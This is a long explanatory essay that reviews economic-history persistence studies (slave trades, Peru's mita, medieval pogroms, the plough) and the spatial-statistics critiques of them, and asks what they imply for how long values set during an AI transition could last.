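# Persistence studies in economic history as evidence on how long values set during an AI transition could last

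## What persistence studies measure and what lock-in means

Persistence studies use statistics to link an event or condition in the distant past to much later differences between places or peoples. Economists write most of them. These studies have tied the African slave trades to present-day incomes and trust, a colonial system of forced labour to poverty in Peru, and medieval pogroms to anti-Jewish violence in interwar Germany.

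If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do, somebody's values will shape the machines and institutions of that period. People who think about the long-term future are interested in persistence studies because effects that have lasted for centuries might help show how long those values would last. Whether they do depends first on what the studies measure, which is narrower than the word "persistence" suggests.

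Reviewers disagree about how much time must pass between cause and outcome for a study to count as a persistence study. Some economic historians require at least 100 years. Alexandra Cirone and Thomas Pepinsky, in *Historical Persistence* (2022), accept causal effects that operate over a decade or more, provided they explain differences between places. Cirone admits in *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a Broadstreet blog post, that the ten-year mark is fairly arbitrary. In the articles she and Pepinsky collected, about half of the causal arguments span decades and 47% span centuries, so much of this literature concerns periods that could fit within one lifetime.

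The studies also differ in what they compare. Some measure the same trait at both dates, such as hostility to Jews in 1349 and in the 1930s. Others relate two different variables, such as slave exports and later income. Only studies that measure the same trait twice track a value over time, and Hans-Joachim Voth thinks these are a minority (*Persistence – Myth and Mystery*, 2020).

### The three steps of a persistence study

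Jaime Sevilla's *Persistence* (2023) re-analyzes seven well-known papers. It appears on the website of *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism, which he defines as the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. Sevilla describes a standard three-step design: find a correlation between a past cause and a later outcome, make the case that the link is causal, and identify the mechanism that carried it.

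One of the seven papers, by Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, is about the plough. Giuliano retells its reasoning in *Sticky Traditions* (2026). Ploughing takes strength, so in societies that used the plough, men did the fieldwork while women worked at home. Norms formed around that division of labour and outlasted the farming that produced them. To test this, the three economists matched records on more than 1,200 ethnic groups to the places where their descendants live now, and ran a regression.

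A regression fits a straight line through the data:

y = α + βx + ε

Here x is the historical cause in each place (how widely its people's ancestors used the plough), and y is the later outcome (the share of women in the labour force). The slope β is the difference in y that goes with a one-unit difference in x, α is a baseline common to all places, and ε is everything else. Because x and y are measured in different units, Sevilla reports a standardised effect, which is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in the cause. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a place from the average.) For the plough, the standardised effect is −0.32.

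Economists use the t-statistic to judge whether an estimate like this could be due to chance. It divides the estimate by its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would typically push it. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no relation. Economists usually want a p-value below 5%, which means a t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction. The plough estimate has a standard error of 0.15 and a t-statistic of about −2.1, so it just meets that threshold. But the plough study examined several outcomes, and each extra outcome raises the chance that at least one will meet the threshold by luck. When Sevilla corrects for this, the standard error grows to 0.27, the t-statistic shrinks to about −1.2, and the result no longer meets the threshold.

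Even a solid correlation may reflect a common cause, such as a climate or religion that shaped both farming and women's work. The simplest remedy is a control variable, a rival cause that researchers measure and add to the regression so that β compares places that are alike in that respect. But a control can also remove part of the effect under study. Suppose a past harm made a region poor, and poverty made its people distrustful. Controlling for present-day income would then remove the part of the effect that came through poverty, while leaving income out would mix in the effects of poverty that has other causes. Cirone's post calls this choice a "tragic tradeoff".

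Researchers prefer a natural experiment, in which a historical accident exposed some places to the cause and not others, almost at random. *Colonial Persistence* (2025), by James Fenske, Bishnupriya Gupta and Anwesh Mukhopadhyay, explains the two usual ways to use such an experiment. The first is a border comparison between places just inside an old boundary and places just outside it, as in Melissa Dell's study of the forced-labour zone in Peru. It works if nothing else that affects the outcome changes abruptly at the boundary. The second uses an instrumental variable, a third quantity that affected the cause and could affect the outcome only through it.

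The plough study uses the land's suitability for different crops as its instrument, because ploughing helps in growing wheat, barley and rye but not sorghum or millet. The researchers keep only the part of plough use that crop suitability predicts, and test whether that part is still associated with fewer women in work. They can check statistically that crop suitability predicts plough use, but no test can prove that it affects women's work only through the plough, so that assumption rests on argument.

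Sevilla pools the seven correlations into an average standardised effect of 0.28, and the five estimates from natural experiments into an average of 0.11. Both figures are rough, because the papers study different causes over different time spans and Sevilla deliberately picked the results that best withstood checking. The effects are also small. In a regression with a single cause, squaring the standardised effect gives the share of the variation between places that the cause accounts for, which is about 8% for 0.28 and about 1% for 0.11.

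Evidence for the last step, the mechanism, often comes from the children of immigrants. They grow up under the same laws and in the same economy as their neighbours, so if they still differ according to where their parents came from, the parents probably passed something on, though researchers cannot tell from this comparison whether it was through genes or upbringing. This kind of evidence is weak for the plough. After a correction, Sevilla finds an effect of −0.01 among immigrants' children, which suggests that any effect works through conditions outside the family. The evidence is stronger in a study of the medieval Western Church by Jonathan Schulz and colleagues. Among immigrants' children in Europe, long exposure to the Church in the parents' country of origin is associated with more individualistic attitudes, with a standardised effect of 0.12, against 0.49 in a comparison of whole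 countries.

### What carries an effect across centuries

Three explanations for persistence recur in this literature: beliefs that parents pass to children, institutions that survive, and material conditions such as roads or the location of cities.

There is good evidence that parents pass on attitudes to their children, but the effect is weak. Voth cites a German survey in which parents' answers about trust and risk explained 7 to 11% of the variation among their mostly grown-up children. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, which would fall below 0.03 after three generations if parents were the only influence. Something else must therefore help sustain norms that last for centuries. Children also learn from peers and other adults, so a norm may be more stable in a community than in any one family. A norm may also last because it is still useful. Nunn, in *The historical roots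 of economic development* (2020), describes Pauline Grosjean's finding that Scotch-Irish settlers brought a "culture of honour", a readiness to meet threats with aggression, to both the North and the South of the United States. It survived in the South, where legal institutions were weaker, but died out where the rule of law was strong.

Institutions can outlast the people who set them up. France and Spain left their colonies legal systems based on Roman civil law, while Britain left common law, and the difference long outlasted the empires. Fenske and colleagues cite a model by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin in which institutions persist for two reasons. Those in power may like things as they are, or they may want a change but hold back for fear that it would set off further changes they would not like.

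Material carriers can preserve an economic pattern without any continuity of belief. In Ghana, towns grew up along the colonial railways and stayed large after the railways fell out of use. The Soviet Union took Königsberg in 1945 and expelled the Germans who had not already fled. Yet the pattern of self-employment across industries there in 2010 resembled that of 1925. The economists who found this suggested that the new residents had absorbed an awareness of where small firms could thrive. Voth prefers the explanation that the Soviets repaired the old factories and industry stayed where it was. That seems more likely, and it means a long-run correlation may not show that a value survived.

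### A gap can last while the values change

Suppose that 20% of people in one region and 30% in another support some norm in 1900, and that by 2000 the figures are 70% and 80%. The ten-point gap has persisted even though values have changed in both regions. A large majority in each now supports a norm that only a minority supported in 1900.

A regression across regions would pick up only the gap between them. The fifty-point rise goes into the common baseline, α, and leaves β unchanged. A standardised β also doesn't show whether the gap has kept its size, because it measures each place against the spread among places at the time. If the two regions had ended at 79% and 80%, nearly all of the difference would have vanished, but their order would have survived and the standardised effect could have been as large as before.

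The historical record shows a pattern similar to the invented example. Nunn notes that the ranking of world regions by income in 1800 perfectly predicts their ranking in 2000, although incomes changed enormously over those two centuries. Voth says that attitudes to homosexuality, corporal punishment and women's work have changed beyond recognition in about forty years, yet persistence studies also find old regional differences in these attitudes. Gaps between regions can last even as the overall level changes. Most persistence studies estimate the gaps, but someone who wants to know whether a society will keep its values needs to know the level.

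Gaps also fade, at least for income. Countries' incomes in 1500 explain 20% of the variation in their incomes in 1998, and their incomes at later dates explain up to 64%. Nobody knows how fast gaps in cultural traits fade. Sevilla plotted the seven effects against the time they spanned and saw no pattern, but seven points would probably not show one even if it existed.

### Path dependence and lock-in

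In the encyclopedia article *Path dependence*, Douglas Puffert defines the term as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes rather than on current conditions alone. His example is the standard railway gauge. George Stephenson had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for his railways. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge, but each new line had to connect with the old ones, and over half of the world's routes now use Stephenson's gauge.

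A model by the economist W. Brian Arthur shows how early chance can decide which of two techniques everyone ends up choosing. Half of the buyers value technique A 2 points more than B, and half value B 2 points more than A. Every ten people who adopt a technique make it worth 1 point more to everyone. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first each chooses the technique they prefer. But once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even buyers who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on, which Arthur calls lock-in.

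In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls an effect path-dependent if it could easily not have occurred had history gone another way. A persistent effect need not meet that condition. If the soil led people to plough, and ploughing shaped their norms, the norms are old, but it is hard to see how they could easily have turned out otherwise. The worry about values set during an AI transition concerns choices that could have gone differently.

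Writers on AI use "lock-in" more broadly than Arthur does. MacAskill adopts the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), where Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make extreme forms of lock-in feasible. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is one example. In global value lock-in, the feature is the values of the powerful. Powerful actors might have come to hold many different values before the lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind periods of at least millions of years.

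The probabilities here are those that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations. This device is odd, but it avoids a problem with Toby Ord's earlier definition, on which key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change. That definition leaves unclear who would find change impossible. A ruling group might be able to change course but never want to, and MacAskill regards that as a central case. As its authors acknowledge, the newer definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze current opinions from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and remains open to argument. It also doesn't draw a sharp line, since "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree.

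Lock-in under this definition does not require anything to stay the same. MacAskill imagines that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence. The dominant country's system of government might then change a great deal over the centuries, but the long-run future could still depend on which country came to dominate.

A persistence study compares real places at past or present dates and estimates how much of the difference between them goes back to an old cause. Lock-in, by contrast, concerns the range of futures still open to one world. In the invented example, the gap between the regions lasted a century, yet support for the norm could still rise from 20% to 70%, and the gap doesn't show whether support could fall again. Lock-in can also occur without a gap between places. If the same values took hold everywhere and nothing could dislodge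 them, x would be the same in every place, and a regression would have no variation in x with which to estimate β.

The effects that persistence studies measure are also much smaller than lock-in would require. Lock-in would have to remove most of the variation in outcomes among places that share the same history. With a standardised effect of 0.28, the standard deviation of outcomes among those places is only about 4% smaller than among places in general.

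## Three findings: the slave trades, forced labour in Peru and medieval pogroms

Of the three studies, only the one on medieval pogroms measures roughly the same trait at both the earlier and the later date.

### The slave trades and African incomes

Between 1400 and 1900, traders took about 12 million enslaved people from Africa across the Atlantic and another 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, Nunn (2008) asked whether the countries that lost the most people were poorer in 2000.

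Nunn first had to work out where the captives came from, since shipping records give only the port or region of departure. He used slave registers, bills of sale and court files that list captives' ethnic origins, which cover 80,656 people for the Atlantic trade. Suppose 100,000 people left from the coast of country A, and these records list four people from A for every one from B, the landlocked country behind it. Nunn then counts 80,000 people for A and 20,000 for B. He tested the method on three samples that give both port and ethnicity, and it placed 83 to 98% of the people correctly.

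He then regressed the logarithm of income per person on the logarithm of slave exports per unit of land area for 52 countries. Countries that had exported more people were poorer, with a standardised effect between −0.36 and −0.62 depending on the controls. If the relation is causal, one of the estimates implies that a country with the average income of $1,249 would have had $1,864 if its slave exports had been one standard deviation lower.

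Nunn argues that the trade drew mostly on the richer parts of Africa, which would mean that earlier poverty doesn't explain why the societies that sold captives are poor today. Portuguese sailors exploring West-Central Africa in the 1470s and 1480s found nobody north of the Zaire river they could trade with regularly. They found a partner in the kingdom of Kongo, which had a central government and a currency. In Gabon, people resisted the slavers violently, and the Portuguese went further south. Countries with denser populations in 1400, which economists take as a sign of prosperity, also tended to export more people later. The population figures are rough, because only regional totals exist for some small countries in 1400, and Nunn divided these up according to where people lived in 1950. If anything, this probably biases the figures against his argument, because heavily raided countries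 had lost people by 1950 and so their earlier populations would be understated.

Nunn used each country's distance from the nearest market in each of the four slave trades as an instrument. He argues that the location of demand had nothing to do with African economies, because planters went where sugar would grow and miners went where there was silver. The estimates with this instrument are roughly twice as large as those without it. However, the distances predict slave exports poorly. The F-statistic, which measures how well an instrument predicts the cause, is between about 2 and 5, and economists usually want at least 10. With all 52 countries and controls for geography, the 95% confidence interval includes every possible value, positive or negative. The causal case therefore depends heavily on the historical evidence about who took part in the trade.

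Nunn proposes a political explanation for why the effects of the slave trades lasted. Raiding set villages against each other and broke up states, and he finds that countries from which more slaves were taken had less centralised states in the nineteenth century and more ethnic division in recent times. He calls this part of the work preliminary because 52 countries are too few to identify a mechanism.

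African countries that had exported more slaves were already poorer in the early 1950s, but the gap widened afterwards and was largest after the late 1960s, when most African countries were independent. If the effect of the slave trades had been steadily fading, the gap should have narrowed. Nunn suggests that weak local states mattered less under colonial rule and much more once new governments had to build on them. If he is right, a historical effect can grow when circumstances change. But the same pattern could appear if something unrelated to the slave trades held these countries back after independence.

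### The slave trades and trust

*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) examines attitudes rather than income. Captives were often victims of people they knew. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Just over 40% had been kidnapped, and almost 20% had been sold by relatives or friends. Nunn and Wantchekon argue that mistrust was useful when people risked being enslaved this way, and that parents then passed it on to their children.

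Nunn and Wantchekon used a 2005 survey of about 21,700 people in 17 African countries. Respondents said how far they trusted their relatives, their neighbours, their local council, and people from their own and other ethnic groups. Members of ethnic groups that had lost more people to the slave trades reported less trust on all five questions, with standardised effects of about −0.10 to −0.16. These effects are small, and slave exports account for only about 1% of the variation between individuals in trust of neighbours. The survey left out Angola, which by Nunn's estimates lost more people than any other country.

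People might be mistrustful because their parents taught them to be, or because the officials and neighbours around them really are untrustworthy. To separate these explanations, Nunn and Wantchekon looked at the 45% of their sample who no longer lived where their ancestors had. People who move take their beliefs with them but leave the old courts and neighbours behind. Each person got two scores, one for their ethnic group's losses to the slave trades and one for the losses of the place where they now lived. For trust in neighbours, the estimate was −0.18 for the group and −0.05 for the place. On the other questions, the group also mattered roughly two to four times as much as the place. This is good evidence that people carried some of their mistrust with them, although movers are more likely to live in cities and may not be typical.

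Again the causation could run the other way, if groups that were already mistrustful sold more captives. Nunn and Wantchekon use a group's historical distance from the coast as the instrument. It predicts slave exports much better than Nunn's earlier instrument did, with an F-statistic of about 22. In Africa, trust is higher further inland. They found no such pattern in ten Asian countries, or in a sample from Chile, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, so living near the sea does not seem to make people mistrustful in general. They could not rule out that slavers caught more of the trusting people, which would matter if trust is partly genetic.

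Nunn and Wantchekon also could not tell whether the effect is permanent. It may persist because mistrustful people choose weak institutions, which let people cheat, and the cheating justifies the mistrust. Or it may be temporary and not have worn off yet. They cite a study of Germany in which 45 years of division left East Germans more favourable to state intervention than West Germans. The study predicted that the difference would disappear within 20 to 40 years of reunification, so the effect would last almost as long as the division had. The slave trades went on for more than 400 years, and the African survey took place only about a century after they ended. If their effect fades on a similar timescale relative to its cause, it would still be visible in 2005 even if it is temporary.

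### Forced labour in Peru

From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities made more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send one-seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. This labour draft, the *mita*, applied to every community on one side of a boundary and to none on the other. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) compared districts on the two sides.

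Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where altitude and population change abruptly. Dell therefore used only a stretch in southern Peru without these abrupt changes. Spanish officials had assessed each district's ability to pay tax just before the draft began, and she found no significant difference in tax rates between the two sides of that stretch. She also left out the city of Cusco, which lies mostly outside the *mita* zone and owes part of its wealth to having been the Inca capital.

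Household consumption in 2001 was about 25% lower in the former *mita* districts. Stunting, where a child is far below the normal height for their age, was about 6 percentage points more common there in 2005, against a regional average of 40%. The stunting result is firmer because it uses the heights of more than 100,000 schoolchildren, while the consumption survey reached at most 71 districts. When Dell controlled for location in the most flexible way, the consumption estimate stayed about as large but was no longer statistically significant.

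A series of mechanisms, rather than a single one, connects 1573 with 2001. The Spanish authorities kept large landowners out of the *mita* zone because their estates, called haciendas, competed with the mines for workers. In 1689 a typical *mita* district had one hacienda, about 11 fewer than Dell estimates it would have had without the draft. After independence, Peru abolished communal landholding, which had been the norm in the *mita* zone, but did not give peasants enforceable titles. Land seizures and revolts followed. Outside the zone, established landowners had secure property and political connections, and in the twentieth century they lobbied for roads. The government broke up the haciendas in the 1970s, but the roads remain. Former *mita* districts have far fewer regional roads, and their farmers are less likely to sell their crops at market.

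Dell presents the step from landowners to roads as a hypothesis, and it needs more support. Outside the zone, districts with more haciendas per person in 1689 had higher consumption in 2001, but the t-statistic is only about 1.6. Her account also conflicts with the well-known argument of the economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff that great estates held Latin America back. She answers that they implicitly compare estate workers with secure small farmers like those in parts of North America. In Peru, she argues, the alternative was a peasantry with little protection from the state, and landowners provided some protection for their own reasons.

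Some of the differences faded. Dell estimates that the *mita* lowered literacy in 1876 by about 2 percentage points, in a region where only 3.6% of people could read or write. In 1940 it still reduced schooling by about a fifth of a year, when the average was less than half a year. By 2001, when schooling in Peru was nearly universal, there was little sign of a gap. There was no gap in local roads either, though a World Bank programme had been working since 1997 to improve them in poor areas.

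Migration complicates the comparison. Men could escape the draft by moving out of the zone, and many did. In parish records from 1689, 52.5% of people in 14 districts outside the zone had ancestors whom the state had assigned to another district, compared with 35% in 15 *mita* districts. In *Migration as a channel of persistence of the effects of Peru’s mining mita*, Carpio and Guerrero (2016) looked for traces of this movement in surnames and found that *mita* districts now have 47% fewer surnames than other districts, and 65% fewer surnames that occur in only one district.

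If the strongest or most skilled people left, part of today's gap may reflect who moved where, and the draft may have done less lasting damage to the places they left. Surnames can't show whether those who left differed from those who stayed, and some names may have disappeared because families died out. Dell acknowledges she cannot settle the question for the colonial period. Recent migration seems to matter less. To allow for the higher rate of arrivals outside the zone, she removed the richest 4.8% of households there, and consumption was still roughly 15 to 23% lower inside the zone.

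### Medieval pogroms and antisemitism in Germany

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and most towns with a Jewish community murdered its members. Nearly 600 years later, Germany's defeat in the First World War set off another wave of antisemitism. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth asked whether it was strongest in the towns where the medieval murders had taken place.

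Voigtländer and Voth found 325 towns with Jewish communities in both periods and a clear record of what happened during the plague. Of these, 235 had pogroms. They treat a pogrom as a sign of how strong antisemitism already was in a town, and don't claim that the pogrom created it. The plague and the lost war made violence more likely everywhere, so in their view it broke out where antisemitism was strongest.

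The averages below come from Voigtländer and Voth. The German People's Freedom Party was a radical antisemitic party that took much of the Nazi vote in 1924, while the Nazi Party was banned. *Der Stürmer* was a violently antisemitic Nazi newspaper.

| Measure | Towns without a plague pogrom | Towns with a plague pogrom |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Vote for the German People's Freedom Party, 1924 | 7.2% | 8.4% |
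| Vote for the Nazi Party, 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Letters to *Der Stürmer* per 10,000 people, 1935–1938 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Synagogues damaged or destroyed in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |
| Deportations per 100 Jewish residents | 24.2 | 35.6 |

All six differences are in the same direction, and all but the one for the 1924 vote are statistically significant after controlling for population and religion. The differences remained when Voigtländer and Voth compared towns with neighbours, typically about 20 miles away, that had the opposite medieval history.

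The contrast in 1920s pogroms is the most striking, but it depends on very few events. Attacks took place in 19 of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom and in 1 of the 88 without. One more attack in the second group would have cut the ratio between the two rates from about seven to less than four. The correlation between medieval and modern pogroms is 0.17, so the medieval record accounts for about 3% of the variation between towns. More than 90% of the towns where Jews were murdered during the plague had no pogrom in the 1920s.

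Jews had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so it is hard to see how hatred of them could persist. Voigtländer and Voth think parents passed it on in small towns with few newcomers, and that local customs helped. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf, for example, celebrated a massacre of 1337 every year until 1968. Lasting economic differences are a less likely explanation, since towns with and without plague pogroms had similar industries, unemployment and Jewish population shares by the interwar period.

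A plague pogrom is an imperfect measure of popular hatred, because town councils also affected the outcome. In Basle the citizens forced a reluctant council to swear to burn the Jews. A town with equally hostile citizens and a stronger council might have had no pogrom. Voigtländer and Voth take the absence of a pogrom as a sign of weaker antisemitism, but the chroniclers seldom explain why a town attacked its Jews or left them alone.

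Historians also disagree about whether Nazism had such distant roots. Daniel Goldhagen argued in 1996 that a long history of antisemitism was ultimately responsible for the Holocaust. Others put more weight on economic and demographic planning or on the war in the East. In a 2004 survey of research on the Nazis' rise, Oded Heilbronner concluded that antisemitism had probably been somewhat underrepresented in the party's propaganda before Hitler took office in 1933, especially in the last years. This makes a Nazi vote a doubtful measure of antisemitism. Voigtländer and Voth largely accept the point, so they prefer to use the 1928 election, when the party was small and campaigned more openly against Jews.

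The Nazi Party won only 2.6% of the national vote that year. From 1930 its support rose everywhere, which made the old local differences harder to see. Medieval history may help explain which towns turned to the Nazis early, but it does not explain why the party's vote then rose across the country.

The link between medieval and modern antisemitism was weaker in the northern ports and trading towns of the Hanseatic League, in southern German cities that were open to trade, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Neither rule by a bishop nor geographical isolation made a direct difference. In the fast-growing cities, newcomers probably diluted the local tradition. In trading cities, hostility to outsiders was bad for business, so parents had less reason to teach it.

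### What lasted and what interrupted it

The studies of trust and of pogroms concern values. The other two concern incomes, and their proposed explanations for why the effects lasted are weak states, land tenure and roads.

Neither of the two studies of values follows a value from the event that established it through to its survival or decline. Voigtländer and Voth observe antisemitism at two points six centuries apart, but not what first made some towns more hostile than others. Nunn and Wantchekon identify an event that may have changed people's values, but they measure trust only once, long afterwards.

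Where these effects faded, the cause was usually a broad change that was not intended to reduce the old difference. People moved to growing cities, merchants dealt with strangers, and Peru put nearly all its children in school. These changes also brought people, money or rules from outside the community. In Africa, by contrast, the income gap widened after colonial rule ended, which is at least consistent with Nunn's view that colonial rule had partly hidden the damage.

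## Whether the findings survive statistical checks

All three findings come from comparing places, and neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation. Ordinary standard errors treat every town or country as a separate piece of evidence. But ten almost identical neighbouring towns hold little more information than one, so a regression that counts them as ten can make a chance pattern look like a firm result.

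### Why two unrelated maps can look linked

Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, explains the problem with two imaginary maps. On the first, height stands for a town's income today. Rich towns mostly have rich neighbours, so the map has broad hills and valleys. On the second, height stands for something unrelated, such as medieval heresy trials, and there are broad hills and valleys here too. Because each map has only a few hills, there is a good chance that the hills on one will line up by chance with the hills or valleys on the other. A regression will then show a strong positive or negative relation.

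In a later paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Conley and Kelly measured how often this happens. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" value. They generated the two sets of values separately, but made nearby towns about as similar as they are in real data. If the towns had been independent, about 5% of such regressions would have had a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction. In the simulation, 38% did, and 8% had one beyond 4. A t-statistic had to reach 4.4 to be truly significant at the 5% level. For estimating an average, the 250 towns held about as much information as 12 independent ones.

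These figures show that spatial autocorrelation can produce large t-statistics even when researchers have not tried many regressions. This undercuts a common argument for persistence studies, that trying many regressions might push a t-statistic just past 2 but could hardly produce the values of 4 or 5 found in this literature. The risk is greater when places cluster on the map, as real towns do. When Kelly used the actual locations of interwar German towns and let the correlation extend to around 300 kilometres, almost a quarter of regressions between unrelated variables gave a t-statistic above 5.

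Geographic trends cause a similar problem. Many things in Italy change from north to south, so any two of them are likely to be correlated even if neither affects the other. Conley and Kelly left trends out of their simulation, and including them would have raised the t-statistics further.

### Thirty studies re-examined

Conley and Kelly then took 30 persistence studies from leading journals and re-ran one of the main regressions from each, with its full set of controls.

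They first added simple geographic trends but kept each study's own standard errors. For comparisons of countries, they controlled for world region and distance from the equator, and for smaller areas they used a smooth curve in latitude and longitude. The median p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.02, and ten of the 30 results lost significance (the paper's introduction gives the number as 11).

Conley and Kelly then ran a placebo test, replacing the historical cause with random noise that had the same spatial pattern. The noise could not have affected anything, so it should have been significant in only about 5% of regressions. They did this for the 24 studies whose historical cause was a matter of degree, which left out yes-or-no causes such as lying inside the *mita* zone. In 21 of the 24, the noise was significant more than 10% of the time under the original methods. The rate was 30% for the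 plough study and 38% for the study of the medieval Church, but only 7% for Nunn's study of African incomes.

They also replaced the modern outcome with an artificial one made of a geographic trend plus noise. In 14 of the 30 original regressions, the real t-statistic was not unusual compared with those from the artificial outcomes. Those regressions could not distinguish an effect of history from geography and chance.

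For the full correction, Conley and Kelly first fitted a flexible surface over the map and used it as a control to remove broad geographic trends. They then divided the map into large regions, usually four, and treated each one as a single independent piece of evidence. With four regions, a t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level.

The p-values below are theirs. Those in the flexible-surface column still assume that places are independent, and those in the last column also include the correction for large regions.

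| Cause and outcome | Original | Simple trends | Flexible surface | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mita* and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.321 | below 0.005 | 0.19 |
| Slave trades and income | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Slave trades and trust in neighbours | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Plague pogroms and the 1928 Nazi vote | 0.012 | 0.012 | below 0.005 | 0.07 |
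| Plough and women's work | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Close kinship ties and individualism | below 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level after the full correction. One, from a paper Voth co-wrote, relates the intensity of the Spanish Inquisition to incomes today. The other relates trust to folktales in which tricksters get punished. Even if none of the 30 effects were real, one or two would pass a 5% test by luck.

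But the 30 corrected p-values don't look like pure chance either. If there were no effects, about half should be above 0.5, and only five are. Some of the effects may be real but too imprecisely measured to confirm, or journals may have picked out the strongest correlations, real or not.

The results in the table fail for different reasons. The *mita* and pogrom results hold up when the flexible surface is added and weaken only when the data are grouped into four regions. The geographic controls are enough to remove the trust result, although Conley and Kelly had also added controls for the main cities of western Nigeria. For income, they found no sign that the errors for neighbouring countries were still correlated, so the p-value of 0.09 is probably fairer than 0.24. The pogrom result is a little weaker in their appendix, with p between 0.09 and 0.12 depending on the number of regions.

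The *mita* result fails when simple trends are included, which matches what Dell found in her own most flexible check. Conley and Kelly did not re-test her firmer result on stunted growth.

Geographic controls can also hide a real effect. The flexible surface accounts for 74% of the variation between countries in plough use, which leaves about a quarter for estimating the plough's effect. If a historical cause varied smoothly across the map, this test would often miss its effect. Conley and Kelly stress that an effect may exist even when the estimate is statistically insignificant. They write that history may matter as much as its proponents believe or as little as most historians suspect, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

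They also checked whether each relation holds within different regions. In 18 of 27 studies, the relation in at least one large region was the opposite of that in the full sample. These regressions left out the original controls, so they are a rough check, but they make it harder to believe that one historical cause worked the same way everywhere.

The size of the effects is also in doubt. Kelly (*Understanding Persistence*, 2020) applied three checks for geographic trends to 25 studies, and the effects typically fell by more than half. Studies with apparently credible methods for identifying a cause did no better than plain regressions.

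### Voth's defence

Voth thinks that persistence is real and that Kelly has greatly exaggerated the spatial problem. He was responding to Kelly's 2019 paper, in which only about a quarter of 27 results held up. Kelly had used the first regression from each study, before the researchers added their controls, and Voth objects that these controls often remove the geographic pattern. His main example is a study by Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann that linked Protestantism to better education in nineteenth-century Prussia. In its simplest regression, noise did better than the real variable 56% of the time. With the full controls, including one for each of 35 districts, noise did better only 1% of the time.

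This was a fair objection in 2020, but Kelly's later work avoids it. Kelly (2021), in *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, used the full controls for twenty studies and still found that few did much better than noise. Conley and Kelly also used full controls. The Prussian result has a p-value of 0.001 in their placebo test with simple trends, which supports Voth, but 0.12 after the full correction. So the dispute is now mostly about how to calculate the standard errors.

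Voth says the usual correction, which Conley devised in 1999, is good enough. It allows for correlation between places within a chosen distance of each other. But in Conley's own simulations with Kelly, the correction helped but still produced too many false positives when the correlation was strong. There is no widely adopted rule for choosing the distance, according to *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026).

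Other accepted corrections give very different answers. Kelly describes a study whose t-statistic of 2.5 is unchanged by Conley's older method but falls to anywhere from 0.9 to 2.4 under other methods. The published p-values are probably too small, but a correction based on four regions may make them too large. Conley and Kelly acknowledge that their choices lean towards caution.

Voth has since worked on the problem himself. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) released software that tests and corrects for an extreme form of spatial correlation, which they accept can lead to spurious results.

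Another of Voth's objections still stands. Kelly tested the pogrom study only on the 1928 Nazi vote, as did Conley and Kelly, and Voth says this makes the study look weaker than it is. For attacks on synagogues in 1938, noise outperformed the medieval record only 2% of the time. Sevilla also found that regression errors were strongly correlated between nearby towns for the Nazi vote but not for the 1920s pogroms. The spatial criticism therefore applies less to the 1920s pogroms, though the 1920s result rests on very few attacks.

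### Unpublished results and small samples

Voth is more worried about publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings and leave out null results. For example, he knows of no paper showing that places which persecuted many women as witches have less equal attitudes to women today. There are good reasons to expect such a link, but he suspects that it can't be proved. If he is right, persistence failed in this case, and the failure won't appear in surveys of the literature.

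The number of possible comparisons makes this worse. Someone with 20 historical variables and 20 modern outcomes could run 400 regressions, and about 20 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Researchers can usually think of an explanation afterwards. Voth suggests that they register their hypotheses before they look at the data, so that readers know how many they tested. He thinks the risk is smaller when a study measures the same trait at both dates, since there are fewer pairs to choose from.

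Sevilla calculated how many outcomes researchers would need to have tried for each result to no longer be significant. The number is only 2 for the plough, 7 for the 1920s pogroms and 8 for African incomes, but 57 million for trust in Africa and 648 million for the medieval Church. Nobody ran that many regressions, so selective reporting can't explain the last two results. But these calculations take the standard errors as given, and they are much less informative if spatial autocorrelation has made those errors too small.

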